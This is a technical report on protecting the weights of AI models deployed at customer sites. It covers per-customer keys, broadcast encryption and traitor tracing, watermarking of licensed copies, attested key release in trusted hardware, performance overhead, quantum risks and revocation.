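The bank model's separate keys still have three uses, even though they do not stop a breached endpoint from leaking the weights.

Separate keys can stop a thief from using a key stolen at one site to decrypt a ciphertext stolen at another, but only if the data keys differ too. In the example with 50 customers and one shared data key, any customer's key opens any customer's file, so all 2,500 pairings of key and file work. With a different data key for each customer, only 50 work.

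Using one data key per customer also requires much less encryption and data transfer than using one per endpoint. If each customer has a single site, the owner still sends each customer only one terabyte, which its 20 endpoints can share. Encrypting the model 50 times would take about two and a half hours at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for CryptoTensors. That is little extra work, but a thief who breaks into a customer's site will often find both the file and the key there.

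The owner can also cut off one customer from future versions. When version 5 comes out, the owner does not wrap its data key for that customer, and nothing changes for the other 49. If all 50 customers shared one key-encryption key, the owner would first have to give the other 49 a new one. The excluded customer may still keep version 4, so the benefit depends on how much better version 5 is.

Finally, a separate key for each endpoint can help trace misuse. If endpoint 412's key appears on a website or in a request from an unexpected place, the owner knows to investigate that endpoint first. The key identifies the endpoint but not the culprit, who may be an employee, the customer or an outsider. The weights don't identify an endpoint unless the owner adds a fingerprint, a small change unique to each copy. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* notes that a fingerprint can identify the leaking device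 but does not prevent private use of the stolen model.

The value of these uses depends on what the thief has taken. The table assumes a separate data key for each customer and each version.

| Theft | Combining thefts from two customers | Cutting off a customer | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | Another customer's key does not open it | Has no effect on the stolen file | The file matches one customer's copy |
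| Endpoint's key | Opens only that customer's file | Protects the next version | The key identifies the endpoint |
| Readable weights | No help, since the thief needs no key | Protects the next version if the owner discovers the theft | No help without fingerprints |
| Root key | No help if the thief also has the wrapped data keys | No help until the owner changes the root | Misleading |

Separate data keys are most useful against the theft of ciphertext. A stolen encrypted file is useless without a key, and separate data keys reduce the number of keys that could later open it. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design for small devices that assumes attackers can easily get the encrypted model. The design uses SP 800-108 inside the device's protected area to derive the decryption key from another key that only software in that area can read. It also uses authenticated encryption,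 because otherwise an attacker might flip bits in the encrypted file and watch how the model's answers change to learn the weights.

If an endpoint's key is stolen, the owner can protect version 5 only by discovering the theft before wrapping the new data key for that endpoint. Otherwise, an intruder who is still inside the endpoint will receive version 5 along with the legitimate customer.

Tracing is misleading after the theft of a root key because the thief can compute any endpoint's key and use it to frame an innocent customer. The owner can avoid this by having each endpoint's hardware generate its own private key, as HDCP 2 receivers can, and wrapping the data key under the matching public key. The thief then cannot derive the endpoint's private key from the root key, so a leaked private key is much better evidence that the leak came from that endpoint.

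## Broadcast encryption and tracing: many devices, one shared content

Pay-TV companies and film studios have long faced the model owner's problem, because millions of devices with different keys must decrypt the same content. Broadcast encryption is the field of cryptography that deals with this problem. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) describes a center that sends one message to every device. All devices can decrypt it except those the center has revoked, which must fail even if they pool all their secrets.

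In broadcast encryption, each device holds several keys and shares most of them with other devices, whereas in card diversification a bank shares one key with each card and uses it only for that card. The center encrypts the content under a data key and wraps the data key under a few of the shared keys. It chooses these so that every permitted device has one of them and no revoked device has any, then puts the wrapped keys in a header in front of the content.

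### The complete subtree method

Naor and colleagues proposed two ways to choose the shared keys. The simpler one, complete subtree, works as follows for 1,024 endpoints:

1. The owner draws a binary tree with one endpoint at each of its 1,024 tips. The tree branches ten times between the top and the tips and has 2,047 nodes, including the tips.
2. The owner generates a random key for every node.
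3. Each endpoint receives the 11 keys on the path from the top to its own tip. All endpoints have the top key, half of them have the next one down, and only one endpoint has the last.
4. As long as there are no revoked endpoints, the owner wraps the data key once, under the top key.
5. To revoke an endpoint, the owner stops using its 11 keys and wraps the data key under the top key of each branch that splits off from its path.

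Suppose the owner revokes endpoint 3 in a tree with eight endpoints. Endpoints 5 to 8 share a key that endpoint 3 lacks, endpoints 1 and 2 share another, and endpoint 4 has its own. Three wrapped keys therefore serve the seven remaining endpoints.

With N endpoints, of which r are revoked, the header needs at most

r · log<sub>2</sub>(N/r)

wrapped keys. For 1,024 endpoints with 10 revoked, this is 66.8, so the owner never needs more than 66.

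### The subset difference method

In the second method, subset difference, a group consists of all endpoints in one branch except those in a smaller branch inside it. In the small tree, "everyone except endpoint 3" is a single group, so one wrapped key is enough.

The owner finds the groups by combining revoked endpoints step by step:

1. Choose two revoked endpoints whose paths meet at a node with no other revoked endpoint below it.
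2. On each side of that node, form a group of all endpoints except the revoked one.
3. Treat the node where the paths meet as a single revoked endpoint, and repeat until only one is left.
4. Form a last group of everyone outside that remaining branch.

Each round removes one revoked endpoint from the list and adds at most two groups, and the last step adds at most one. The header therefore needs at most 2r − 1 wrapped keys, or 19 for ten revoked endpoints. In simulations with randomly chosen revoked endpoints, Naor and colleagues found that the header needed about 1.25r keys on average, or 12 to 13 for ten.

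Each endpoint now belongs to about 4,000 groups, and storing a separate key for each would be wasteful, so the endpoint derives keys from a smaller set of stored labels. For every branch, the owner generates a random label for the top node. A one-way function turns a label into three values: a label for the left child, a label for the right child, and a key. To get the key for "branch i except branch j", the owner starts with the label at i, applies the function along the path down to j, and takes the key produced from the label at j.

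An endpoint in branch i receives the labels of the nodes just off its path. From these it can compute the key for every group in branch i that includes it. It cannot compute the labels on its path, which are used to derive the keys for the groups that exclude it. Across the ten branches that contain it, an endpoint stores 55 labels, plus one key for when the owner has revoked no endpoints.

The table below compares both methods with wrapping the data key separately for each endpoint, assuming 40 bytes per wrapped key, as with AES Key Wrap.

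| 1,024 endpoints, 10 revoked | Wrapped keys in the header | Size of the wrapped keys | Secrets stored per endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrapped key per endpoint | 1,014 | 40.6 kilobytes | 1 |
| Complete subtree | At most 66 | 2.6 kilobytes | 11 |
| Subset difference | At most 19 | 0.8 kilobytes | 56 |

Naor and colleagues proved that both methods withstand any number of cooperating revoked devices, whereas 40 suitable devices were enough to break HDCP. They also note that the center can save storage by deriving all its random values from a single key. That key is a root key like a bank's, and anyone who steals it can open every header.

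### Isolated sites and small numbers of endpoints

Both methods suit devices that are rarely online. Lotspiech gives the example of a disc player, whose only "transmission" is the disc in its tray. It cannot update its keys from one disc to the next, so it must rely on the header and its factory-installed secrets.

A model endpoint on an isolated network is in a similar position. The owner can send version 5 on a set of drives, and the endpoint can open it without contacting a key service. The owner excludes an endpoint by leaving it out of the new header. An online key service cannot serve such a site, but it is better where there is a connection, because it can check an endpoint's hardware before releasing the key and can still refuse after the drives have arrived.

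A header with 1,000 individually wrapped keys works just as well on an isolated network, without a tree, and takes up 40 kilobytes of a one-terabyte file. Subset difference would avoid nearly all of that overhead, but the difference is negligible in a file this large, and each endpoint would have to protect 56 secrets instead of one.

The trees become useful with very large numbers of devices. For about a billion phones (2<sup>30</sup>) with 1,000 revoked, individually wrapped keys would take 43 gigabytes. Subset difference needs at most 1,999 wrapped keys, or 80 kilobytes, and each phone stores 466 secrets. A developer who ships an encrypted model inside a popular app might want this scheme.

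An owner who does use a tree can give each customer a separate branch, so that cutting off a customer counts as one revocation, however many endpoints it has. Naor and colleagues also recommend treating unused places in the tree as revoked. Otherwise, a customer that joins later could decrypt old versions of the model that it never paid for.

### What happened to AACS

*Complete tree subset difference broadcast encryption scheme and its analysis* (Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, 2012) describes subset difference as the most popular broadcast encryption scheme. AACS, the protection system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, uses it. Each disc has a header of wrapped keys, and a licensed player uses its stored secrets to unwrap one of them and obtain the keys for the film.

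In December 2006 a programmer using the name muslix64 published BackupHDDVD, a program that could decrypt HD DVDs if the user supplied the keys. Early in 2007, others found keys in the memory of software players running on ordinary PCs. One was a group key, called a processing key, which worked for every disc released up to then because their headers all divided the players into the same groups.

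In April 2007 the organization that licenses AACS revoked the affected software players, and their makers gave customers updates with new keys. The organization also demanded that websites remove the processing key, which prompted many more people to post it. Discs with new headers reached shops in late May, and a processing key for those headers was public by the end of the month.

The revocation worked as designed, since the old players' keys did not open the new headers. But nobody can change the header on a disc already sold, so the first processing key still opened all the earlier discs. The attackers also found the next key within weeks, because the new software players ran on the same kind of PC as the old ones.

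Film studios could accept this more easily than a model owner can. They publish new films every week, so each revocation protects some new content for a while. A developer releases a major model perhaps a few times a year, and a thief who decrypts one version has most of what the developer was trying to protect.

### Tracing a leaked key

A publisher that wants to revoke a device must first find out which device's keys have leaked. Chor, Fiat and Naor introduced traitor tracing for this purpose in 1994. Their work dealt with pirate decoders, illegal boxes that contain keys from one or more legitimate devices. A decoder can be hard to take apart, so the publisher treats it as a black box and watches how it responds to test messages.

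The version by Naor and colleagues works with either of their trees:

1. The publisher sends the decoder a normal header, with one wrapped key for each group, and confirms that it can decrypt the content.
2. The publisher replaces the wrapped keys with random data, one group after another, until the decoder fails. The last group replaced contains a device whose key is in the box.
3. The publisher splits that group in two, wraps the data key separately for each part, and repeats the test.

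In a complete subtree with 1,024 devices, ten splits are enough to narrow the whole tree to a single device. If the box contains several devices' keys, the publisher revokes the first device it finds and repeats the search until the box stops working. Naor and colleagues point out that this may not identify every device involved, but it makes the box useless for future content.

A leaker can avoid this kind of tracing by publishing the data key, which is the same for everyone. Naor and colleagues suggest encrypting different parts of the content under different data keys, so that the leaker has more to send. This would do little to protect model weights. If the owner split a terabyte into a million parts, each with its own random key, the keys would total 32 megabytes, which an ordinary internet connection can send in seconds.

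Tracing is also less useful for weights because a thief has no reason to sell a box containing an endpoint's key. It is simpler to pass on the decrypted weights, which contain no keys. To trace leaked weights, the owner must give each copy its own fingerprint.

### Giving each recipient a different copy

Fingerprints would have been useful after the leaks at Meta and Mistral. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. Mistral blamed the leak of one of its models on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers". *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes both cases and introduces a way to mark each licensee's copy.

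Their method, PPMoE, is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. Each licensee gets a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. For each of the 64 combinations of position and value, the researchers train a small set of changes to the model's attention layers, which come before the router. The changes have almost no effect unless the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase, in which case they make the router select a particular expert. To create a licensee's copy, the owner adds the 16 sets of changes that match that licensee's code.

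Training took one to two hours on a single AI chip for the two models that the researchers timed, and each further copy took a few seconds on a desktop computer. The owner can read the code in a leaked copy either by entering the trigger phrases and seeing which experts the router chooses, or by subtracting the original weights and working out which changes remain. Liu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and up to 10,000 licensees, and identified the right licensee every time when nobody had tampered with the copy.

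The marks also survived a good deal of tampering:

- After fine-tuning (further training on new data), the owner could still read at least 98% of the symbols from the router's choices.
- After an attacker removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, the router's choices revealed only 69% to 77% of the symbols, but the weights still revealed all of them.
- When the owner could only send prompts and read the text that came back, 234 of 240 codes were completely correct.

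The fine-tuning test ran for only 300 steps of two examples each, and Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power. A state that steals a frontier model could train it for much longer.

Marking also made the models slightly worse. On four standard tests they kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average, but one model's reading comprehension score fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible, but it might matter to a developer that competes on benchmark scores.

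Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, watermark a model without any training by calculating small changes to the table that converts tokens into numbers. They use a different secret key for each user and report that the marks survive fine-tuning, the removal of weights and lower numerical precision. *EmbTracker* (2026) describes a related method for models that several organizations train together. The method gives each participant a copy with a different trigger by replacing a single entry in that table.

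### Fingerprints in the model's answers

Another approach is to train each copy on a set of secret questions and answers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) use ordinary English sentences as the questions and choose answers that are sensible next words but that the model would rarely produce by itself. They embedded 24,576 of these pairs, called fingerprints, in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of quality.

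After fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, 77% of the fingerprints survived when the model had learned 1,024 of them, and just over 60% survived when it had learned 8,192. The owner does not need all of them to identify the model, since an unrelated model would be very unlikely to give hundreds of the expected answers.

A thief who runs the model as an online service can interfere with the questions or answers as well as retrain the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods of this general kind against such interference. Eight failed completely, including the one that had put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama. The attacks made the other two fail in 94% and 65% of checks, and the service remained useful to customers. An owner who can only send questions to a suspicious service should therefore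 not rely on these fingerprints. Obtaining the weights themselves, for example through a court order, is much better.

### Customers who combine their copies

Customers who compare their copies can see where the copies differ and try to remove the fingerprints. The simplest way is to average the weights. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that combining copies of an image generator can damage the fingerprints while the model still produces good pictures. It proposes a method that makes the combined model unusable, so the owner does not have to trace it.

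The classical defense is a code in which any small group of recipients still has many symbols in common. The members cannot find those symbols by comparing copies, because their copies agree there. In Tardos codes, the best-known kind, the necessary length is proportional to

K<sup>2</sup> · log(N/ε),

where K is the number of colluders, N the number of recipients and ε the acceptable probability of error. Doubling the number of colluders requires a code four times as long, while doubling the number of recipients makes little difference. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), a paper on marking images, cautions that these guarantees do not carry over directly to marks made by neural networks, because an attacker can blend values instead of choosing between symbols.

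Experiments are therefore more informative than the formula. PPMoE uses a code of the Tardos type, and Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of different numbers of copies to test it:

| Code | Colluders the owner could identify among 100 licensees | Among 1,000 | Among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 symbols with 4 values | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 symbols with 16 values | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Each number is the size of the largest group in which the owner correctly identified every member in every trial. With 50 customers, even the code with 16 symbols should be more than enough, since 20 companies seem unlikely to conspire to leak a model.

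Nasery, Hayase and colleagues considered colluders who run several copies side by side and compare the answers. They gave each fingerprint to a random 24.3% of the copies. With 2,048 fingerprints, each copy has about 500, and any three copies have about 29 in common. Three colluders' copies agree on those 29, so the colluders give the expected answers. In tests with 2,048 copies, the owner could almost always identify at least one of the three from these answers. The researchers did not test colluders who also fine-tune the model.

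A thief can also merge a stolen model with an unrelated one. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) reports a fingerprint that survives both merging and fine-tuning. It measures how the model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer, so the owner does not have to alter the weights. The fingerprint can prove where a stolen model came from but not which customer leaked it, because every copy has the same one.

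### Delivering marked copies

Marked copies differ, so the owner cannot send everyone the same ciphertext. With 50 customers and a 1-terabyte model, one marked copy per customer would mean storing 50 terabytes. A method like PPMoE avoids most of this storage because it changes only some of the attention layers and leaves the experts unchanged. If the marked layers made up 5% of the model, the owner could encrypt the common 950 gigabytes once and prepare 50 marked parts of 50 gigabytes each, for a total of about 3.5 terabytes. All customers could share one data key for the common part, but each marked part needs its own key. Otherwise a customer could decrypt another customer's part and leak a model carrying that customer's mark.

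PPMoE also requires the owner to keep the original, unmarked weights secret. A thief who steals them has a model that can't be traced to anyone, and can compare it with a marked copy to find the marks. The owner should therefore also run marked copies in its own data centers, with a different code for each site, and keep the unmarked original encrypted in storage except when making new copies.

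## Releasing the weight key only to verified hardware

A bank knows which chip holds a card's key because it loads the key before the card leaves the building, but a model owner often has to send a key to a machine that somebody else bought, installed and connected. Deriving a separate key for that machine doesn't help if the owner can't tell whether the recipient is a protected server or a laptop imitating one. In attested key release, the key service addresses this by sending the data key only after the machine has passed attestation.

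### From knowing a key to proving what a machine is

In the schemes described so far, an endpoint unwraps the data key with another key it already holds. With attested release, the endpoint needs no secret in advance. The key service's policy lists the measurements (hashes) of approved software, and the endpoint's hardware signs a statement of the measurements it finds.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting any of the owner's secrets in the program that runs inside the TEE, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract them. The program is a general loader that receives the weights separately and can run many models. Its code can be public.

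The list of approved measurements then becomes as sensitive as a key. A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that an approved program with a function for exporting data still has that function after attestation. Someone therefore has to read the source code and check that the running program was built from it.

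One way to check that a program matches its source code is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. The owner, the operator and the customer can each build the program and compare the results. Without such a check, whoever builds it could add a hidden way to copy the weights or the customer's prompts. The build tools need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about Intel's SGX, an early TEE. The talk showed that developers were downloading build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

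The policy must also reject a TEE running in debug mode, because the operator can inspect the memory of such a TEE.

### The exchange, step by step

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner has already encrypted the weights and wrapped the data key under a key-encryption key that stays in the key service. The release then works as follows:

1. The operator starts the approved program in a TEE and copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.
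2. The program generates a new public-private key pair. The private key stays inside the TEE.
3. The program opens an encrypted connection to the key service, using a protocol such as TLS, which also protects websites.
4. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurements and the new public key. The program sends this document and the wrapped data key to the service.
5. The service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy.
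6. If they match, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it under the new public key and sends back the result.
7. The program decrypts the data key with its private key and uses it to decrypt the weights inside the TEE.

If D is the data key, K the key-encryption key and pk the new public key, the three essential messages are

stored copy = Wrap(K, D)

evidence = Sign(chip's key, measurements | pk)

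reply = Encrypt(pk, D).

All the traffic passes through ordinary software on the host, which the operator controls. This is acceptable because the signature covers the public key. If the operator replaces the public key with their own, the signature no longer matches. If they forward the evidence of a genuine machine elsewhere, the reply is encrypted for that machine's TEE, so the operator can't read it.

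This also makes the key service's most dangerous command safer. The command encrypts the data key under a key that the caller supplies. That would normally be reckless, but here the hardware signs a statement of where the matching private key is held. The protection therefore depends on the check in step 5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a key service that validates the signature incorrectly could release the data key to a malicious program. Even a correct check fails if an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key.

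### A nonce and evidence from two processors

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of its reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' machines, a verifier checks evidence on behalf of the key service. The verifier first sends the endpoint a fresh nonce, which the endpoint must include in the evidence it returns.

The nonce forces the endpoint to prove its current state. Without it, an endpoint could answer with evidence from last month, and the service would encrypt the data key under last month's public key. The reply would often be useless to an attacker, but one who had since broken into the old TEE and taken its private key could read it.

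In NVIDIA's design, the verifier also has to check both the CPU and the GPU (the AI chip). The key arrives in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that protects a whole virtual computer on the CPU, but the multiplications run on the GPU. If the verifier checked only the CPU, a genuine virtual machine might load the weights onto a GPU whose protection was switched off, where the operator could read them.

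Software inside the virtual machine collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and itself, all tied to the same nonce. The GPU signs its part with a private key that NVIDIA builds into the chip during manufacture. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and unapproved GPU settings. A key broker, the part of the key service that releases keys, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key over a secure channel.

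The division of work between the model provider and the operator suits a customer's own data center. The provider builds and signs the virtual machine's software, encrypts the model and writes the release policy. The operator configures the hardware and launches the virtual machine but cannot change what runs inside it without changing the measurements. The provider places the keys and the policy in an on-premises key service, so the protection also depends on who controls that service.

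Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a simpler arrangement, in which only the GPU can obtain the key and the CPU just passes along encrypted data. The owner would then not have to trust the CPU's software. They also describe attaching a GPU without its own protection to a TEE on the CPU, but consider this less secure because the data travels between the two processors unencrypted.

### Where wrapping and derivation fit

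Attested release wraps the data key for storage and uses public-key encryption to deliver it. The key-encryption key never leaves the service, so endpoints do not need one. In the example with 1,000 endpoints, the owner can replace the 1,000 wrapped copies of the data key with a single 40-byte copy. When an endpoint requests the key and passes the check, the service unwraps this copy and encrypts the data key for that endpoint.

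The fresh key pair serves the same purpose as the derived endpoint key, but a thief with the root key can't compute the pair's private key. The service is still a root in the graph, because whoever controls it can unwrap the data key.

Neither the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic nor NVIDIA's exchange derives endpoint keys from a root key. However, the public-key encryption itself usually includes a derivation step. When the encryption uses elliptic curves, as is common, a function such as HKDF derives a symmetric key from the two sides' shared secret.

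An owner can also use the version and customer levels of the derivation scheme inside the key service to derive a separate key-encryption key for each customer-version pair. The customers' endpoints don't need to change, because they never receive these keys.

### Samsung Knox: one package for many phones

Samsung Knox, the security platform on Samsung's phones, uses wrapping, derivation and attestation to protect the much smaller models inside apps. It works in four steps:

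1. During a one-time setup, the phone proves through attestation that it is running trusted Samsung software. A key server then sends it a private key, called the Model Origin Key, from an HSM. The key goes to a small program in TrustZone, the TEE in the phone's processor.
2. A developer encrypts a model with Samsung's tool, which generates a random Model Root Key and a random salt. From these and two different constants, HMAC derives one key to encrypt the model and another to authenticate its usage policy.
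3. The tool encrypts the Model Root Key under the public half of the Model Origin Key and puts it in a package with the encrypted model and the policy.
4. When an app loads the model, the TrustZone program recovers the Model Root Key and derives the two keys again. The Knox service checks that the policy allows the app.

Despite its name, the Model Root Key is specific to one package, and extracting it doesn't expose any others. The Model Origin Key matters more. Samsung doesn't specify whether all phones receive the same one, but many probably share it, since a developer can encrypt a model once and distribute the package to everybody. If so, anyone who extracts the key from one phone can open every package encrypted under it. HID's iClass readers had the same weakness. An attacker can also buy as many phones as they need to extract the key.

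According to Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model*, developers may publish the encrypted package openly. The TrustZone program passes the decryption key to the Knox service, which decrypts the model and sends it to the phone's processors. Model data can remain in GPU memory for some time after the app closes its session. Samsung says it aims to protect models from third-party apps, which is much easier than protecting them from someone who has taken control of the phone's system software.

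### NVIDIA's designs and the companies using them

NVIDIA has published versions of its architecture for the two usual ways of running software on a customer's servers. One version uses virtual machines and has a reference implementation by the security company Fortanix. The other uses Kubernetes, a system for managing software in containers, and has an implementation by Red Hat. NVIDIA last revised both in June 2026.

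NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026). It is for AI developers who want a dedicated server in someone else's data center and full control of its software. NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies the environment, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. The model owner is therefore also the software operator, although the provider still houses the machine.

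Several companies have adopted or plan to adopt the technology:

- Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with Fortanix to protect its weights and customers' audio on the premises of regulated businesses.
- Dell and SpaceXAI protect proprietary weights on servers in companies' own data centers.
- Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault, its service for running models in isolation.
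- Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, is due to use NVIDIA's protected GPUs.

These examples show that companies want the protection, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. NVIDIA's summaries omit how many endpoints hold each model and how the partners divide their keys.

The hardware is also getting closer to the size that frontier models need. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between AI chips outside the scope of their 2025 design, although a large model has to run on many chips. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers can encrypt traffic among up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single protected area. The weights can stay inside a larger protected area, but it also contains more hardware and software that might have a flaw.

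### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's standard puts the release conditions in a manifest, a file that travels with the model. The manifest identifies the exact weights and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence an endpoint must provide. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign it.

The exchange closely resembles the one Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, with a single-use challenge and a fresh public key in the signed evidence. As with CryptoTensors, the key service must be configured in advance with which signed conditions to trust.

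Siddique demonstrated the check in his article for the Agentic AI Foundation by submitting two requests against the same manifest. The service released a placeholder key for the first request, which had the approved measurement, and refused the second because its measurement was not on the list.

OPAQUE's public test suite covers many more cases. Pogorelec reports that the suite's 91 checks fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They test the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the handling of the key while the model runs, and the rules for models derived from the original. All of them use synthetic evidence and none verifies a GPU's signature, so the suite leaves out the part of the exchange that is hardest to get right on a real AI server. Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification.

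OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. That is better evidence, but OPAQUE also wrote the standard. A model owner should repeat the test on the hardware it plans to use and include requests that should fail, such as one with an old nonce and one from a GPU with its protection turned off.

### One model key or one for each customer

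The published descriptions mostly leave open whether customers share a data key.

| Design | What the endpoint receives | When it must prove itself | Separate key for each customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The data key | Whenever it requests the key | No rule |
| NVIDIA | "The model key" | Usually once, at startup | Not specified in the exchange |
| Samsung Knox | A private key that can open many packages | Once, at setup | No, one for each package |
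| Weight Custody Manifest | "The model key" | At release and at every renewal | Not specified in OPAQUE's article |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closest to a recommendation. They advise against using the same key in the key service to protect too many copies of a model, though they don't specify a limit, because a thief who obtains that key may be able to decrypt them all.

An owner could therefore follow any of these designs and still give all 50 customers the same data key. Separate data keys are better, and with attestation they also let the owner set a different policy for each customer's key. If an administrator approves the wrong software for customer 12, an attacker can exploit the mistake only with customer 12's ciphertext.

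### The cost in speed

Attestation barely slows a running model because it normally happens once, before the first request. The ongoing slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares the output per GPU of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, with protection on and off. NVIDIA ran the model at 8-bit precision on an HGX B300 server with SGLang. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

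| Requests at the same time | Loss of output with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss is 4.9% with the shorter prompts and 2.8% with the longer ones. An owner planning for busy servers and short prompts should expect 93% to 95% of normal performance, though some loads do reach the "up to 98%" that NVIDIA advertises. At a 4.9% loss, an owner with 1,000 endpoints would need about 52 more to serve the same customers.

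Each piece of work that the CPU sends to the GPU takes slightly longer in protected mode, so sending work in many small pieces adds more delay than sending it in a few large ones. This is probably why longer prompts are usually slowed less. NVIDIA changed SGLang and a related library to reduce the delay, and an endpoint running older software may slow down more.

Both tests in the comparison ran in a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any overhead from moving from an ordinary server to a virtual one. The table also omits the delay before the first token, although NVIDIA lists it among its measurements. Slower transfers to the GPU should also make the weights take longer to load, but they load only at startup.

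Even a 7.5% loss of speed is tiny compared with the loss from homomorphic encryption, so speed is a poor reason to run valuable weights on unprotected chips.

### Recorded exchanges and quantum computers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could keep stolen ciphertext and might one day decrypt it with a quantum computer. If the weights are encrypted with AES and a 256-bit key, the key exchange is the easier target. The best known general quantum attack on a 256-bit AES key would still take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, but a large quantum computer could quickly solve the problems that the common public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on.

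An attacker could therefore record the exchange today, later compute the endpoint's private key from its public key, and recover the data key. Deleting the private key after use does not prevent this. The TLS connection adds another layer of encryption, but an attacker could break it in the same way if it relies on the same kind of mathematics. The operator is well placed to record the exchange because the traffic passes through the host.

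If all 1,000 endpoints share a data key, an attacker who records the key exchange with any one of them and later breaks it can decrypt any copy of the ciphertext. Re-encrypting the weights later would not help, so the exchange must resist future attacks from the start.

The usual remedy is to add a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, such as ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024. The two sides combine its result with that of an elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker must break both. Doing this in the TLS layer is enough if the TLS connection runs all the way from the key service to the TEE. The middle size of ML-KEM adds a public key of 1,184 bytes and a reply of 1,088 bytes, or about 2.3 megabytes for 1,000 endpoints. This overhead is small enough to make sense even for an owner who expects the weights to be obsolete before anyone builds a quantum computer that can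 break the elliptic-curve exchange.

The banks' method offers another defense. If an endpoint already has a derived symmetric key from an earlier, secure delivery, the owner can require both that key and the private key to unwrap the data key. The recording alone is then useless, as long as the endpoint's derived key and the root key stay secret.

The signatures on the attestation evidence are less urgent to replace, because someone who forges a signature in 2040 cannot use it to decrypt traffic recorded in 2026. The signatures still need replacing before quantum computers can forge them, which may require new chips because the signing keys are part of the hardware.

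Samsung's design is more exposed to quantum computers than the server designs, because an attacker would not need to record anything. The package contains the Model Root Key, encrypted with an elliptic-curve method, and Samsung Knox includes the public half of the Model Origin Key in its encryption tool. A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the private half and open every package made for that key. This may be tolerable for a small model in a phone app, but a developer should not copy the design for frontier weights.

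### What revocation can still do

When an owner revokes an endpoint's access, the key service refuses the endpoint's next request for the key. But a running endpoint already has the weights in memory, so it has no reason to request the key again. If the design checks the hardware only at startup, the endpoint can keep serving the old model until someone restarts it, and an operator who wants to keep the model can avoid restarting the endpoint.

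The owner can revoke a customer, a particular chip or a version of the software. Revoking a software version is important when someone finds a flaw in it. If the owner releases a corrected version but leaves the old one's measurement on the approved list, an attacker with access to a suitable machine can start the old version, pass a genuine attestation, receive the data key and use the flaw to steal it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, where "enclave" is another name for a TEE.

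The owner must therefore add the new measurement, update the endpoints and then remove the old one. If the owner removes it too early, endpoints that restart before their update will not get a key, but waiting for the slowest customer leaves the flawed program usable everywhere. With a separate policy for each customer, the owner can remove the old measurement for the 49 customers who have updated.

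A lease makes revocation faster. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation article that the Weight Custody Manifest requires an endpoint to renew its authorization at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase its key.

A revoked endpoint can keep running until its lease expires. With a one-hour lease, that takes at most an hour and about 30 minutes on average. If 1,000 endpoints each renew once an hour, the key service receives 24,000 requests a day, which is a light load. But an hour-long failure of the service stops every endpoint. With one-week leases, the service receives only about 143 requests a day, and endpoints that renew early can keep running through a longer failure, but a revoked customer may keep using the model for up to a week. An isolated site needs long leases or someone to carry the renewals in.

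The endpoint's own software must enforce the lease. Attestation can show that the approved program contains the code to do so, but the program also needs a reliable clock. If the operator can slow the clock, they can extend a one-hour lease indefinitely.

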